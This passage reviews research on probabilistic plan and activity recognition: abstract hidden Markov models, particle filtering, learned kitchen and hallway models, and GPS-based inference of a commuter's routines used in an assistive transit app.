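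In the invented example, suppose a blurred sighting leaves a probability of 0.9 that the agent left by the south door and 0.1 that it left by another. The probability of S is 0.42 if it used the south door. The same calculation with the remaining probabilities gives 0.10 if it used another door. Weighting these two figures by the probabilities of the exits gives an overall probability of about 0.39.

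A plain filter with 100 independent particles samples a door and an exit for each particle, then estimates the probability of S as the fraction of particles with exit S. The correct value is 0.39, and this estimate would typically be off by about 0.05. A Rao-Blackwellised filter samples only a door for each particle and attaches the calculated probability of S given that door, either 0.42 or 0.10. The average of these probabilities is typically off by about 0.01, because the filter avoids the random error that comes from sampling exits.

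For the AHMM, Bui and colleagues sample the agent's state and the highest level at which a policy ended, since these are the two things that reduce the belief state to a chain. Each particle is therefore one guess about the path and the timing of the policies, plus the exact chain of policy probabilities that follows from this guess. When a new sighting arrives, the program goes through these steps for every particle:

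1. Use the chain to find the probability of each cell that the agent could have moved to.
2. Multiply each of these by the probability that an agent in that cell would produce the new sighting. Add up the products, and multiply the particle's weight by the total.
3. Draw one of the cells at random, in proportion to the products.
4. Starting with the action and moving up the levels, draw a policy and then whether it has ended. Stop at the first policy that has not ended. Keep the highest level that ended and throw away the drawn policies.
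5. Update the chain exactly, treating the drawn cell and endings as known.
6. If somebody needs a forecast, read the probability of the exit, or of a policy at any other level, from the chain.

The forecast is the average of these probabilities over all particles, with each particle counting in proportion to its weight.

Suppose a particle has the agent in a doorway, with probability 0.6 of going through and 0.4 of staying in the room. The sighting would occur with probability 0.3 if the agent had gone through and 0.1 if it had stayed. The products are 0.18 and 0.04, so the program multiplies the particle's weight by their sum, 0.22, and moves the agent through the door with probability 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82. Because the draw takes the new sighting into account, few particles end up in places that the sighting makes improbable. In the building, the fourth step has only one outcome, since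 the drawn cells determine which rooms and wings the agent has left.

With N particles, an update takes time proportional to N on average. An update that includes a forecast takes time proportional to N × K, because reading the top of the chain requires working through all K levels. A plain particle filter also takes time proportional to N × K. The advantage of the Rao-Blackwellised filter is that adding levels doesn't add anything to sample, so Bui and colleagues conclude that its sampling error doesn't depend on the height of the hierarchy.

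The computation can grow exponentially again when a state has many features. If the state includes the agent's position, whether it has its coat and whether each door is locked, a table of all the combinations doubles in size with each yes-or-no feature. The algorithm avoids this table by drawing the action first and then the features given the action, since an action usually affects only a few of them. When the features are independent given the action and the observer sees each one separately, the computation grows in proportion to the number of features.

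This helps with the restriction that a policy depends only on the current state, because including some of the past in that state now takes less computation. *A General Model for Online Probabilistic Plan Recognition* (Bui, 2003) stores the record of the past in the policies instead. Each policy has an internal memory that changes as the policy runs. This allows a richer class of plans, and the same kind of filter can still do the inference.

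The choice of what to sample and what to calculate depends on which part of the model is easy to calculate exactly. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, make the opposite choice to Bui and colleagues. Their agent moves through open space towards a circular goal, whose position, size and intended arrival time are unknown. They sample these three unknowns and calculate the agent's position with a Kalman filter, which is exact when motion is linear and noise is normally distributed. A particle's goal never changes, so when Wang and colleagues resample, they also add some random new particles to keep the whole space covered.

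### The simulated building

Bui and colleagues tested their filter on the eight-room building. They chose the policy probabilities by hand and used them to simulate an agent's walk. To imitate a poor sensor, they let each sighting fall on any of the eight cells around the agent's true cell, with fixed probabilities. The filter took the policy hierarchy and the noisy sightings as input, and returned probabilities for the agent's next door, its way out of the wing and its final exit.

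For comparison, they ran a particle filter that samples every layer. Like the Rao-Blackwellised filter, it resamples and uses the latest sighting when it draws new particles, so the main difference between the two is the Rao-Blackwellisation. They ran both filters 50 times for each number of particles, N, and measured how much the estimated exit probabilities varied between runs. For both filters, the standard deviation closely followed c/√N, where c is a constant for each method.

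| | Samples every layer | Samples only cells and endings |
|---|---|---|
| Error constant c | 0.26 | 0.055 |
| Standard deviation at N = 1,000, from c/√N | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Time per update for the same N | 1 | About 2 |
| Efficiency coefficient (variance × time) | 0.0018 | 0.000235 |

The efficiency coefficient doesn't depend on N, because doubling the number of particles halves the variance and doubles the computing time. The ratio between the two coefficients is 7.7, which Bui and colleagues report as an eightfold gain, meaning that their filter needs about an eighth of the computing time for the same precision. Calculated from the other figures, the gain would be slightly larger, at about 11 times. The plain filter needs (0.26 / 0.055)², or about 22, times as many particles for the same precision, but their filter takes about twice as long per update, which halves the gain. For the gain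 to be eightfold, their updates would have to take closer to three times as long.

Either way, the saving is large enough to matter for a program that has to keep up with a moving person. The test used only the three-level building, though, so the claim that the error stays the same as the hierarchy grows taller is supported only by the argument about what the filter samples.

The error in this test is the variation between runs caused by the filter's random draws, not the distance between its answer and the agent's true exit. A program that ignored the sightings and always gave each exit a probability of 0.25 would have zero error. Low error is informative for a particle filter because its answer converges on the model's exact posterior as the number of particles grows, so less variation means that a typical run is closer to that posterior. The test does not show whether the posterior is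 right about the agent.

The simulation could not have settled it, because the designer used the same hand-chosen probabilities to generate the walk and to interpret it. If real people in the building took the south door half as often as the designer supposed, the simulated agent would still have taken it at the rate built into the filter. The noise also matched the filter's model.

In research on reconstructing objects from scattered waves, using the same model to make test data and to interpret them is called an "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) recounts that Colton and Kress coined the term and warned against the practice because it leads to trivial success. Wirgin thinks the warning goes too far. In one of his examples, a program has to locate a mirror from a single measurement of reflected light, and even with a perfect model it finds infinitely many positions that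 fit. A test under ideal conditions can therefore reveal an ambiguity that is inherent in the problem. The tie between S and E is such an ambiguity. It appears even when every probability in the model is correct, so better sensors and more particles would not remove it.

Synthetic data from the model are the right choice for checking a program. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a systematic way to do this, which is to simulate many data sets from the model, run the algorithm on each, and check that the true values fall where the calculated posteriors imply they should. This would have been a stricter test of the filter than measuring the variation between runs. A program that always answers 0.25 would show no such variation, but it could still fail this test if the agents' starting points made some exits more likely. According to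 the paper, though, the procedure checks only the computational part of the analysis. Testing the model's assumptions requires a separate study of how well it predicts.

The practice is still common. Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials with 1,200 particles, and their filter's final estimate of the goal's position was off by about 0.23 metres on average. The simulated agent followed the same equations of motion that the filter assumed, so this figure measures the filter's accuracy when the observer already knows how the agent moves.

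In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) compared several methods, including a particle filter with a hand-coded model of motion. In a simple simulation with three candidate goals, the filter's most probable goal was the right one 74.8 per cent of the time. On recordings of real pedestrians at intersections, this fell to 54.2 per cent. The share of moments at which the filter gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92 rose from 14.2 to 28.6 per cent.

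Anschel and Keren attribute the filter's loss of accuracy to errors in its motion model. Those errors are probably only part of the explanation, because the pedestrians' paths also stay ambiguous for longer than those in the simple simulation. The filter's accuracy had already fallen to 64.2 per cent in a harder simulation with four goals and longer ambiguous stretches. Anschel and Keren's own method, which learns from recorded paths how agents move, lost 19 points between the simple simulation and the pedestrians, almost as many as the filter's 20.

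## A laboratory watched by six cameras

Bui and colleagues also tested their filter on real people in a corridor, two small offices and a computer vision laboratory at Curtin University. People entered and left the corridor through a left or a right entrance. Six fixed cameras with overlapping views covered most of the floor, and a tracking program used their video to produce about two position readings a second. The readings were unreliable because the video was noisy and objects sometimes blocked a camera's view.

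As in the simulated building, the model divided the floor into cells and assumed that each reading fell near the true cell. The simulated agent had followed the same probabilities that the filter used, but the people at Curtin moved for their own reasons, which the designers had to guess when they wrote the policies. They arranged these policies in three levels.

| Level | Region | Policies |
|---|---|---|
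| Top | The whole scene | Leave by the left entrance; leave by the right entrance |
| Middle | Corridor and offices | Leave by the left entrance, the right entrance or the laboratory door |
| Middle | Laboratory | One policy for a typical user |
| Bottom | Corridor | One for each destination |
| Bottom | Open floor of the laboratory | One for each destination, and "walk around" |
| Bottom | Linux server, NT server, printer and each office (five regions) | Use what is there, or pass through |

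The laboratory policy represents a typical visit, such as going to the Linux server and then to the printer. Bui and colleagues note that different groups of users might each need their own policy at this level, but they wrote only one.

### Person 1's exit

The first set of curves shows the probability that person 1 is leaving by each entrance. The probability for the left entrance rises at first, as he heads that way. He is in the laboratory by reading 50, and the curve stays almost flat until reading 310, a little over two minutes later. The probability falls when he leaves the laboratory, turns right and goes into office 2. It rises again, approaching 1, when he comes out, turns left and walks towards the left entrance.

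The flat stretch has the same mathematical cause as the tie between S and E in the earlier example, because people bound for either entrance follow the same laboratory policy. The floor plan in that example forced everyone through door C, whereas the tie at Curtin came from the policies the designers defined. Person 1's movements in the laboratory may have contained clues about where he would go next, but the model could not use them.

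More laboratory policies would help only if people bound for different exits used them at different rates. Suppose the designers had written one policy for collecting a printout and another for working at a server, and that 60 per cent of people bound for the left entrance came for a printout, compared with 20 per cent of those bound for the right. An observer who was sure that someone had come for a printout could then triple the odds they gave to the left entrance.

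The dip at office 2 is harder to interpret. Person 1 may have meant to visit the office and then leave by the left entrance, in which case his goal never changed and the fall in the curve was misleading. The top level has no policy for visiting an office on the way out, so the model has to treat a right turn as evidence about the exits. He may also have intended to leave by the right and changed his mind in the office, which would produce much the same curve.

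### Standing beside the Linux server

Another curve shows the probabilities for person 1's time at the Linux server. When he enters the region, "using the Linux server" and "passing through" are equally probable. The probabilities diverge only as he stays in the same place. The system then identifies his behavior as "using the Linux server", which Bui and colleagues confirm is correct.

Standing still is evidence that a person is using the server rather than passing through. Suppose a person using the server stays in the same cell from one reading to the next with probability 0.9, and a person passing through does so with probability 0.6. Each reading without movement then multiplies the odds of "using" by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Six of these readings, which take three seconds, raise the odds from even to about 11 to 1.

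The same arithmetic applies to somebody who stops beside the server to read a message or talk to a colleague. Standing still is improbable under one of the region's two policies, so the other gets nearly all the probability. The observer can safely conclude that the person isn't just crossing the region, but can conclude that they are using the server only by relying on the designers' assumption that people don't stop there for anything else.

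The model's treatment of time is also crude. If the chance of staying in a cell is the same at every reading, the most probable length of a stay is always a single reading, whatever the average. Suppose people spend an average of ten minutes, or 1,200 readings, at the server. The chance of staying from one reading to the next is then 1,199 in 1,200, and about one visit in ten should last less than a minute. Someone who has been there for nine minutes also has the same expected time left as someone who has just arrived.

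Ordinary hidden Markov models have this problem too. *Explicit state duration HMM for abnormality detection in sequences of human activity* (2004) argues that an accurate model of behaviour must account for how long activities last. Duration can matter more than location when detecting abnormal behaviour. For example, a person standing at a stove for five minutes is probably cooking, but one who has stood there for three hours may need help.

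### Two people, no accuracy rate

The remaining curves follow person 2 across the open floor of the laboratory for about 40 seconds. The system correctly identifies the behaviour as "walk around", which it could do only because the designers had included aimless walking among the candidates.

Bui and colleagues also repeated their comparison with a particle filter that samples every layer. The efficiency coefficient, where lower is better, was about 0.011 for their filter and 0.06 for the plain one. This is a roughly fivefold gain, compared with eightfold in the simulated building. The whole system ran in real time on two 1-gigahertz computers.

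The test therefore shows that the method was fast enough for live tracking and that its output made sense for two people. Bui and colleagues report no accuracy rate, and two trajectories would be too few to calculate a useful one. They also don't say how they chose these two.

Person 1 and person 2 were in the rooms at the same time, but the AHMM describes a single agent, so it cannot represent how one person's behaviour depends on the other's. If one of them had stopped to wait for the other, the model could only have treated the stop as related to the nearest machine. In 2004, Suchi Saria and Sridhar Mahadevan extended the AHMM to teams of cooperating agents, who can follow a joint policy. The designer then has to decide when a joint policy ends. Two people carrying a table finish together, but two people searching for a lost key can both stop as soon as one of them finds it.

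### Giving a policy a memory

An abstract policy selects the next step from the current state alone, so it can only partly capture the order of a visit to the server and then the printer. A person who has just left the server region is still next to it, and the policy can make the printer the likely next stop from there. But the policy can't distinguish a first visit to the printer from a second.

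Nguyen and Venkatesh, in *Discovery of Activity Structures Using the Hierarchical Hidden Markov Model*, give an example where this matters. Somebody who wants to print goes to a computer, then to the printer, and perhaps back to the computer to print something else. If the printer is out of paper, they go to the paper store and return to the printer. Suppose a policy without memory sends a person at the printer to the paper store with probability 0.2. The probability is the same for a person who has just come back with paper, so under this policy a second trip in a row is as likely as the first.

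Bui's 2003 extension, the abstract hidden Markov memory model, gives each policy the internal memory this requires. A policy uses the agent's state and its own memory value to select the next lower policy, and the memory value can change when a lower policy ends. In the printing example, the memory needs two values, "paper not fetched" and "paper fetched", and it switches from the first to the second when "go to the paper store" ends. The designer can then keep the probability of a first trip at 0.2 and set the probability of a second at 0.01.

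The memory changes what the observer can infer from a second trip. Suppose the only other candidate is a technician who is refilling every printer in the building and would make a second trip with probability 0.5. A second trip then favours the technician by 2.5 to 1 without the memory (0.5 to 0.2) and by 50 to 1 with it (0.5 to 0.01).

A designer could store the same information in the agent's state, as with the person who went back for a coat. But a policy's memory belongs only to that policy and disappears when it ends, so other policies don't need to take it into account. The chain of tables from the previous section still works if each link joins pairs of policy and memory value, but the tables get bigger. Four policies with two memory values each make eight combinations, so a link between two such levels has 64 entries instead of 16.

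Nguyen, Bui and colleagues used the memory model in a surveillance system in 2003. The memory made the policies more expressive, but according to Nguyen and Venkatesh, the system's designers still worked out the structure of each behaviour by hand, after watching how people typically moved when carrying it out.

### Learning the layers in a kitchen

Bui and colleagues had already sketched how a program might learn the policies. If it could observe each policy separately, it could fit the lowest level as a set of hidden Markov models and find the selection probabilities at the higher levels by counting. Nguyen and Venkatesh took a similar approach in 2005, using a related model, the hierarchical hidden Markov model.

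Their room had a door, cupboard, fridge, coffee machine, stove, dining table and chair for watching television. Two cameras watched it, and the model divided it into 24 cells about a metre across. The lower layer contained 12 "primitive behaviours", each a walk from one landmark to another, such as "cupboard to fridge". The upper layer contained three "complex behaviours": having coffee, having a snack and having a meal.

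A complex behaviour selects the next walk according to which walk has just ended, whereas an abstract policy selects according to where the agent is. The complex behaviour doesn't use the person's position, but walks usually start near their first landmark and end near their last, so "cupboard to fridge" tends to be followed by a walk that starts at the fridge.

The recordings don't show most of these variables, so the program learned the model's probabilities with expectation maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model to incomplete data. EM starts with provisional probabilities and uses them to estimate the hidden variables at each moment. If a person takes a step and the current model gives a probability of 0.8 that they are walking from the cupboard to the fridge, EM counts it as 0.8 of a step on that walk and divides the other 0.2 among the alternatives. The program calculates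 new probabilities from the totals and repeats the process until they barely change.

Nguyen and Venkatesh compared two ways of using EM. In one-phase learning, the program estimates the walks and the complex behaviours together. In two-phase learning, it first learns each walk from 15 recordings of that walk alone, and then learns how the complex behaviours combine the walks. The second phase used 45 recordings of people carrying out a complex behaviour, each labelled with the behaviour's name. The researchers started every complex behaviour with equally probable links between all 12 walks, then removed the links whose learned probability was very small.

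Fifteen recordings are not much data for modelling movement across 24 cells. The program reduced the data it needed by describing each walk with nine probabilities, one for staying put and one for moving to each of the eight neighbouring cells, and rotating them to point towards the landmark. On the walk from the door to the cupboard, the probability of staying in the same cell from one reading to the next was about 0.55, and nearly all the rest was for moving to one of the three cells ahead.

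In the learned structure for having coffee, the person walks from the door to the cupboard, then to the fridge, the dining table and back to the cupboard, from which the cycle can repeat. In one odd branch, which has probability 0.04, "cupboard to fridge" leads to "fridge to TV chair". The model then nearly always continues with "fridge to dining table", although the person should now be at the chair. Nguyen and Venkatesh explain that the chair is near the fridge. The branch could come from someone sitting down briefly or only passing close to the chair.

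They then tested both versions on 30 new recordings.

| | Two-phase learning | One-phase learning |
|---|---|---|
| Complex behaviour identified correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the time that the most probable walk was the right one | 86.5% | 21.3% |

The perfect scores at the top were relatively easy to achieve. In the learned structures, each complex behaviour starts with a different walk: from the door to the cupboard for coffee, to the TV chair for a snack and to the stove for a meal. A program that recognised only the first walk could therefore name the behaviour. The test also judged the answer at the end of the recording, when the program had seen everything. The scores give little evidence of how the program would handle harder cases, such as two activities that begin alike.

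In the lower row, one-phase learning produced a model that always identified the right activity but was wrong about the current walk nearly four-fifths of the time. Labelling might explain some of these errors. If nothing tied each hidden behaviour to its landmarks at the start, EM could have learned a sensible set of walks but numbered them differently from the researchers, and they would have been scored as wrong. Even so, a correct answer at the top of a hierarchy does not guarantee that the layers below match the steps that people would name.

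### Whether the layers are needed

Nguyen and Venkatesh argue that a flat hidden Markov model, with no layers, is inefficient for complex behaviour. Their experiment doesn't test this, because both of its models are hierarchical. *Learning and detecting activities from movement trajectories* (2005) also uses a hierarchical hidden Markov model for indoor activities, but compares it with a flat one. It estimates all the levels at once and reports better recognition than with either the flat model or a hierarchical model in which activities can't share parts.

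Sharing is probably the main advantage of the hierarchy, since a flat model can represent the same behaviour with a separate state for every combination of activity, walk and cell. In the kitchen, that would be 3 × 12 × 24 = 864 states. The flat model would have to learn how people walk from the cupboard to the fridge separately for coffee and for a snack, while a model with shared parts learns that walk once, from the recordings of both. A tree-shaped hierarchy without sharing has the same duplication as the flat model.

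Osentoski, Manfredi and Mahadevan, in *Learning Hierarchical Models of Activity*, tested the value of layers in the AHMM itself. They collected most of their data in 2004 or earlier with a stationary robot that measured distances with a laser. A program compared successive scans to find the moving person and produced a trajectory of 6 to 30 positions for each walk. One set of recordings came from a laboratory hallway and another from the entrance to a university floor. A third set, which other researchers had recorded with three robots, showed a person moving about a house.

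The researchers used EM to fit two AHMMs. One has a single level of behaviour above the positions, and they treat it as the flat model. The other has two levels. They trained each on recordings with labels for the type of walk and then on the same recordings without labels. The table shows the share of test walks that each version classified correctly.

| | Laboratory hallway | Entrance | House |
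|---|---|---|---|
| Types of walk | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Training walks | 18 | 64 | 33, reused for testing by cross-validation |
| Test walks | 18 | 16 | 33 |
| Guessing | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| One level, no labels | 61% | 75% | 58% |
| Two levels, no labels | 83% | 75% | 61% |
| One level, labels | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Two levels, labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Osentoski and colleagues conclude that hierarchical models do better when classification is especially difficult. This is plausible because the walks in the hallway overlapped for most of their length, and a second level lets walks share the stretch along the corridor and differ only at the end. But the evidence is thin. Without labels, adding the second level meant that four more of the 18 walks in the hallway were classified correctly, none at the entrance, and one more of the 33 in the house. With labels, it meant only one more across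 all three places. EM's results can also vary with its random starting values, and the results table gives only one figure for each model.

Adding labels helped much more than adding a second level. In the house, labels raised the one-level model's score from 58 to 100 per cent, while a second level without labels raised it to 61.

### Intentions and recurring patterns

The hand-written policies at Curtin had names such as "using the Linux server" because the designers had a purpose in mind for each. EM instead learns a layer by searching for the probabilities that make the recordings most likely, and a layer can make them more likely even if it groups movements in a way no person would recognise. This may have happened with one-phase learning in the kitchen.

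When Osentoski and colleagues used EM to train the model without labels and let the highest behaviour end freely, it learned behaviours that changed frequently during a walk. They had to fix the model so that the highest behaviour never ended. The researchers therefore supplied the assumption that a person crossing a hallway has one aim from start to finish. This seems natural, but EM had fitted the same trajectories without it.

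In the two-phase kitchen model, the lower layer usually matched what the person was doing, but again this was because people had recorded and named each walk separately. The names also describe routes more than reasons. The coffee machine stood in the same place as the fridge, so "cupboard to fridge" covers both going to make coffee and going to get milk. Position alone can't separate the two, so even a model that tracked this walk without error would not show why the person made it.

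Changing the room would better test whether a layer represents an intention. Suppose somebody moves the coffee machine next to the door. A person who wants coffee will go to its new position, but the learned behaviour will keep predicting the old route, like the AHMM in the building with a blocked door, because it contains only a sequence of places. If the layer represented a desire for coffee and knowledge of where the machine was, changing that knowledge would be enough to change the predicted route.

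Interruptions could provide similar evidence. If a person leaves the cupboard to answer a phone call and later returns to finish making coffee, their intention has lasted through the interruption. A model of typical sequences may treat the call and the return as two unlikely events, or as the start of a new activity. The kitchen recordings were poorly suited to this question because each shows a person carrying out one activity whose name the researchers already knew.

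Neither the kitchen study nor the robot study changed the layout between training and testing, so either an intention or a habitual route could explain their results. For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. For example, a robot that has to keep out of people's way in a familiar hallway only needs to know their usual routes. The difference matters more when an observer wants to predict what someone will do if their usual route is blocked.

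## A commuter tracked by GPS for sixty days

The systems at Curtin and in the kitchen covered a few rooms, and their designers chose the important places in advance. No designer could do this for every resident of a city. The program in *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines* (Liao, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) instead learns one person's usual destinations, bus stops, parking places and routes, using only GPS readings and a map of the streets and bus network. It then predicts where the person is going and detects departures from routine.

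Henry Kautz, whose logical recogniser could not prefer a common plan to a rare one, co-wrote the GPS paper. A later talk, *Understanding Human Behavior from Sensor Data* (Kautz, Fox and colleagues, 2005), listed what plan recognition had lacked in 1985: probabilities, an allowance for users' errors, and "grounding", or a connection to the physical world. The GPS program was an attempt to supply all three.

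### From a street position to a goal

The model has three layers, and the program has to infer everything in them from the GPS readings.

| Layer | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Novelty: whether the person is following a known routine | Known routine |
| Middle | Goal | Home |
| Middle | Trip segment | Bus from the stop near work to the stop near home |
| Bottom | Mode of transport, speed, position on the street map, position of the car | On a bus at 30 km/h, halfway along a block, with the car at home |

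The bottom layer represents the city as a network of streets and footpaths that meet at intersections. A position is a street and a distance along it. Most GPS readings fall slightly to one side of the street, so the program assigns each one to a nearby street, with closer streets more probable. Speed depends on the mode of transport. Somebody on foot moves only at walking speeds, while a bus or car can be slow or fast. A fourth mode, "building", is for when the GPS signal has been missing for a long time.

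The person can board a bus only near a bus stop and can drive off only from where the car is parked. The program tracks the car's location, assuming nobody else moves it. If the person drives to work and takes the bus home, they can't start the next morning's trip by car.

A trip segment is a stretch of travel with one mode of transport, a start and an end. The journey home from work might consist of a walk to the bus stop, a bus ride and another walk. A segment gives the probability of each turn at each intersection rather than a fixed route, so it is a policy in the sense used earlier.

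Liao and colleagues point out that the goal and the trip segment can serve as two policy levels of an AHMM. The goal selects a segment, much as a wing policy selects a room policy, and the segment selects the turns. When the person reaches the end of the segment, the goal selects another that starts there. As in the building, policies end from the bottom up, so a goal can end only when a segment has just ended at the goal's location. This shared structure let the researchers reuse Bui and colleagues' Rao-Blackwellised filter for the upper levels. Most of their new work was on the bottom level, which in the AHMM was only a grid of cells.

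The commuter model differs from the building model in two other ways. Its top-level policy can change during tracking, because a table of goal-to-goal probabilities supplies a new goal when the old one ends. Each trip segment also has only one end location, while a room policy can end at any door. Someone who gets off the bus a stop early never completes the segment, so the model has to treat what they do next as novel unless another known segment fits.

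A fixed chance of boarding the bus at each reading would make very short waits too common, as at the Linux server. Liao and colleagues instead draw the whole waiting time when the person reaches the stop, with every length up to a maximum equally likely, then count it down. They found this far more robust.

### Learning places without labels

The program first has to find the goals and the places where the person changes transport. It starts by using EM to fit a flat model, which has only the bottom layer, to the GPS readings. From this it estimates how long the person spent on each street and how often they changed modes of transport there.

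The program isn't told when the person was on a bus, but the map narrows the possibilities. In *Inferring High-Level Behavior from Low-Level Sensors*, Patterson, Liao and colleagues measured how much this helps, using 12 hours of GPS records from one of them. Without information about buses, a flat model identified the mode of transport correctly 60 per cent of the time. Adding the bus stops and routes raised this to 78 per cent, and learning the traveller's habits with EM raised it to 84 per cent.

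Liao and colleagues then applied two fixed thresholds. A place counted as a goal if the person had spent more than an hour there in total, and a street counted as a bus stop or parking place if the estimated probability of changing transport mode there was at least 0.85. The program merged neighbouring streets into one goal. It found the person's six most common destinations (home, work, a grocery shop and three friends' homes) and all the frequently used bus stops and parking lots. The program identified the six destinations only as places where the person spent time, and the researchers named them by hand.

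The time a person spends at a place is an imperfect guide to how much it matters. Liao and colleagues give the example of a parent who drops off children at school, which is the whole purpose of the trip but takes only a moment. A lower threshold would include the school, but it would also include traffic lights where the person waits. Even the one-hour threshold could exclude the school and include a traffic light. Over the roughly 22 weekdays in thirty days, a two-minute stop at the school each day adds up to 44 minutes, while a 90-second wait at a light in each direction adds up to 66.

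*Location-based activity recognition* (Liao, Fox and Kautz, 2005) describes a separate model that finds and labels significant places in one step, taking the person's activities into account. This avoids fixed thresholds, but according to the 2007 paper, the group's models of this kind were not designed to predict goals or detect errors.

Once the program has its list of places, it adds the middle layer and runs EM again. This second run estimates how often each goal follows another, which trip segments the person uses for each goal, and which way they turn at each intersection during each segment.

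### How early the program knew the goal

The data came from one person who carried a small GPS unit for 60 days. The researchers trained the program on the first 30 days and tested it on the other 30. They compared it with a model by Ashbrook and Starner that predicts the next goal from the previous two and ignores the path between them.

| Share of the trip completed | Sequence of goals only | Hierarchical model |
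|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| A quarter | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Three quarters | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Much of this accuracy comes from the regularity of the person's life. Before the trip begins, the hierarchical model is already right about two times in three, using only the last goal. The other model does slightly better at that point because it uses the last two goals. Observing the path then lowers the hierarchical model's error rate by 9 percentage points in the first quarter of the trip, 7 in the second and 16 in the third. Routes that share their early stretches and separate later would produce this pattern, as with S and E in the building, but Liao and colleagues don't break down the errors by route.

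The figures also exclude trips to novel goals, according to a footnote to the same table in an earlier version of the paper, Liao, Fox and Kautz (2004), *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines*. The program could not have predicted those goals because they weren't among its candidates. Neither version gives the number of trips. Results from a single commuter also can't show how well the method would work for someone with a less regular life.

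The program could probably have done better at the start of a trip. It doesn't use the time or the day, so it gives somebody leaving home the same probability of going to work at eight on Monday morning as at eight on Saturday evening. According to the 2004 paper, adding the time of day and the day of the week should greatly improve the program's predictions.

Liao and colleagues also tested how far ahead the program could predict the route and the mode of transport. In half the cases, the hierarchical model was correct for 43 city blocks, and the flat model for 5. At an intersection near the office, the flat model has to average over trips home, to the shop and to friends, while the hierarchical model has separate probabilities for each trip segment. Because errors accumulate, a small difference in accuracy at each block greatly changes how far ahead a model can predict. A model that predicts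 each block correctly with probability 0.87 has an even chance of getting five in a row right, while an even chance of getting 43 in a row right requires a probability of about 0.984.

However, the traveller did not make a separate decision at each of the 43 blocks. When researchers gave the flat model the mode of transport in the earlier study, half its predictions for bus travel were correct for at least 17 blocks, while its predictions for walking failed much sooner. Those records included the same 92-block bus ride several times, and the passenger had nothing to decide until it was time to get off. A model can therefore score many correct blocks just by recognising a long bus ride.

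### A trained model against an untrained one

The top layer compares how well two models explain the same GPS readings. The trained model includes this person's goals and habits. The flat, untrained model is constrained by the street map and the bus stops but isn't tuned to any route. While the person follows a routine, the trained model gives the readings a higher probability, because it concentrates its predictions on the usual streets. When they do something new, the untrained model gives the readings a higher probability, because its predictions aren't concentrated on those streets.

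Liao and colleagues rejected adding an "unknown goal" to the list because any place could then be a goal or a point for changing transport, and the filter would need a huge number of particles to cover the possibilities. In 2004, they ran the trained and untrained models in separate trackers and compared them. In 2007, they put both models into one particle filter, where each particle follows one model and occasionally switches to the other.

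Patterson, Liao and colleagues (2004), in *Opportunity Knocks*, give the calculation for two separate trackers:

H = P(readings | untrained model) / P(readings | trained model)

P(abnormal) = H / (H + 1)

Suppose three streets lead on from every intersection. The untrained model gives each a probability of 1/3, while the trained model gives the usual street 0.95 and each of the others 0.025. A usual turn then multiplies H by about 0.35, and an unusual one multiplies it by about 13. If H starts at 1, two usual turns bring the probability of abnormal behaviour down to 0.11, and an unusual third turn raises it to 0.62.

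A long stretch of normal behaviour makes this test slow to respond. After ten usual turns, H is so small that the person would have to make five unusual turns in a row before the probability passed 0.5. Patterson and colleagues had this problem when they tracked users for a long time. One of their solutions was to keep the probability from falling below 0.01, which reduces the five turns to two in this example. Another was to use only the most recent readings.

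In one test from 2004, the person took his usual bus home but stayed on past his usual stop. The program was not given his destination. After the stop, the probability of the trained model fell quickly and that of the untrained model rose, because staying on the bus did not match his learned routine.

### The wrong bus

In the 2007 paper, the person told the program that he was going home and then took a bus towards a friend's house. Both bus routes were part of his routine, as he had used them during the training period. The two routes ran along the same streets for the first 700 seconds, and the program gave a high probability to normal behaviour during that time.

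The bus then made a turn that he had never taken on the way home. The researchers had run the program in two ways on the same readings. When they fixed the goal as home, which they call clamping, the probability of an error jumped at the turn. When they left the goal open, the program could not detect an error because the route was an ordinary way to reach other familiar goals.

The program could detect the missed stop without being told the person's destination because it didn't fit any part of his learned routine, whereas the wrong bus was unusual only for a trip home. A second experiment, on foot, gave a similar result. The person left his office and, after about 125 seconds, turned away from his usual parking spot. When the program had been given his destination, its confidence that he was behaving normally began to fall at that point. Otherwise it stayed fairly steady, since he had often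 taken other paths from the office.

Even when the program can tell that behaviour is novel, it still has to decide whether the person has made a mistake. Liao and colleagues calculate this as

P(error) = P(novel) × P(error | novel)

The GPS readings affect only the first factor. The researchers set the second by hand and left learning it to future work. They suggest it could be 0 for people who rarely make mistakes and should be much higher for people with cognitive disabilities.

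The experiments without a stated goal used prior odds of 3:1:2 for typical behaviour, error and deliberate novelty. One in three novel trips was therefore assumed to be an error, and the probability of an error could never rise above a third, however far the person strayed from every known route. A passenger who falls asleep and misses the stop produces the same readings as one who stays on the bus to try a new restaurant, so the program can distinguish them only through its designers' assumptions about the passenger.

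Once the commuter had stated his destination, the researchers set to zero the probability that he would deliberately do something new, so any departure from his known routes home counted as an error. This assumes that he won't change his mind. If he had said "home" and then decided on the bus to visit his friend, the curve would have jumped at the same turn.

### Opportunity Knocks

Patterson and colleagues built the program into an assistant for people with mild cognitive disabilities who could use public transport if they had help with occasional confusion or memory lapses. The user carries a GPS sensor and a mobile phone, which sends the readings to a server. The assistant is called Opportunity Knocks because the phone plays the sound of a knock on a door when it has something urgent to show.

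The phone displays pictures of up to four likely destinations, and the user picks one. When someone has spent long enough at a new location, the phone prompts them to photograph it and then uses the photograph instead of a name. If the person has travelled to the chosen destination in more than one way, the phone prompts them to choose one and then gives directions for the usual route. Picking a destination also gives the program a stated goal, which it needs to detect that the user has taken the wrong bus.

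In the published test, a user who had carried a GPS logger for 30 days pretended to be confused at work, selected home as the destination and boarded a bus to a friend's house. The phone made a knocking sound once the probability of an error passed 80 per cent, which happened after the bus left the route home. The user got off and selected home again. The program had never observed a trip home from that spot, so it got a route from an online bus planner, which sent the user back to the main road to catch another bus.

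The test showed that the parts worked together when someone acted out a known mistake. It couldn't show how often the phone would knock unnecessarily over weeks of ordinary travel, or whether a confused passenger would understand the alert. Patterson and colleagues were still seeking permission for a study with the intended users.

### Larger datasets and their privacy costs

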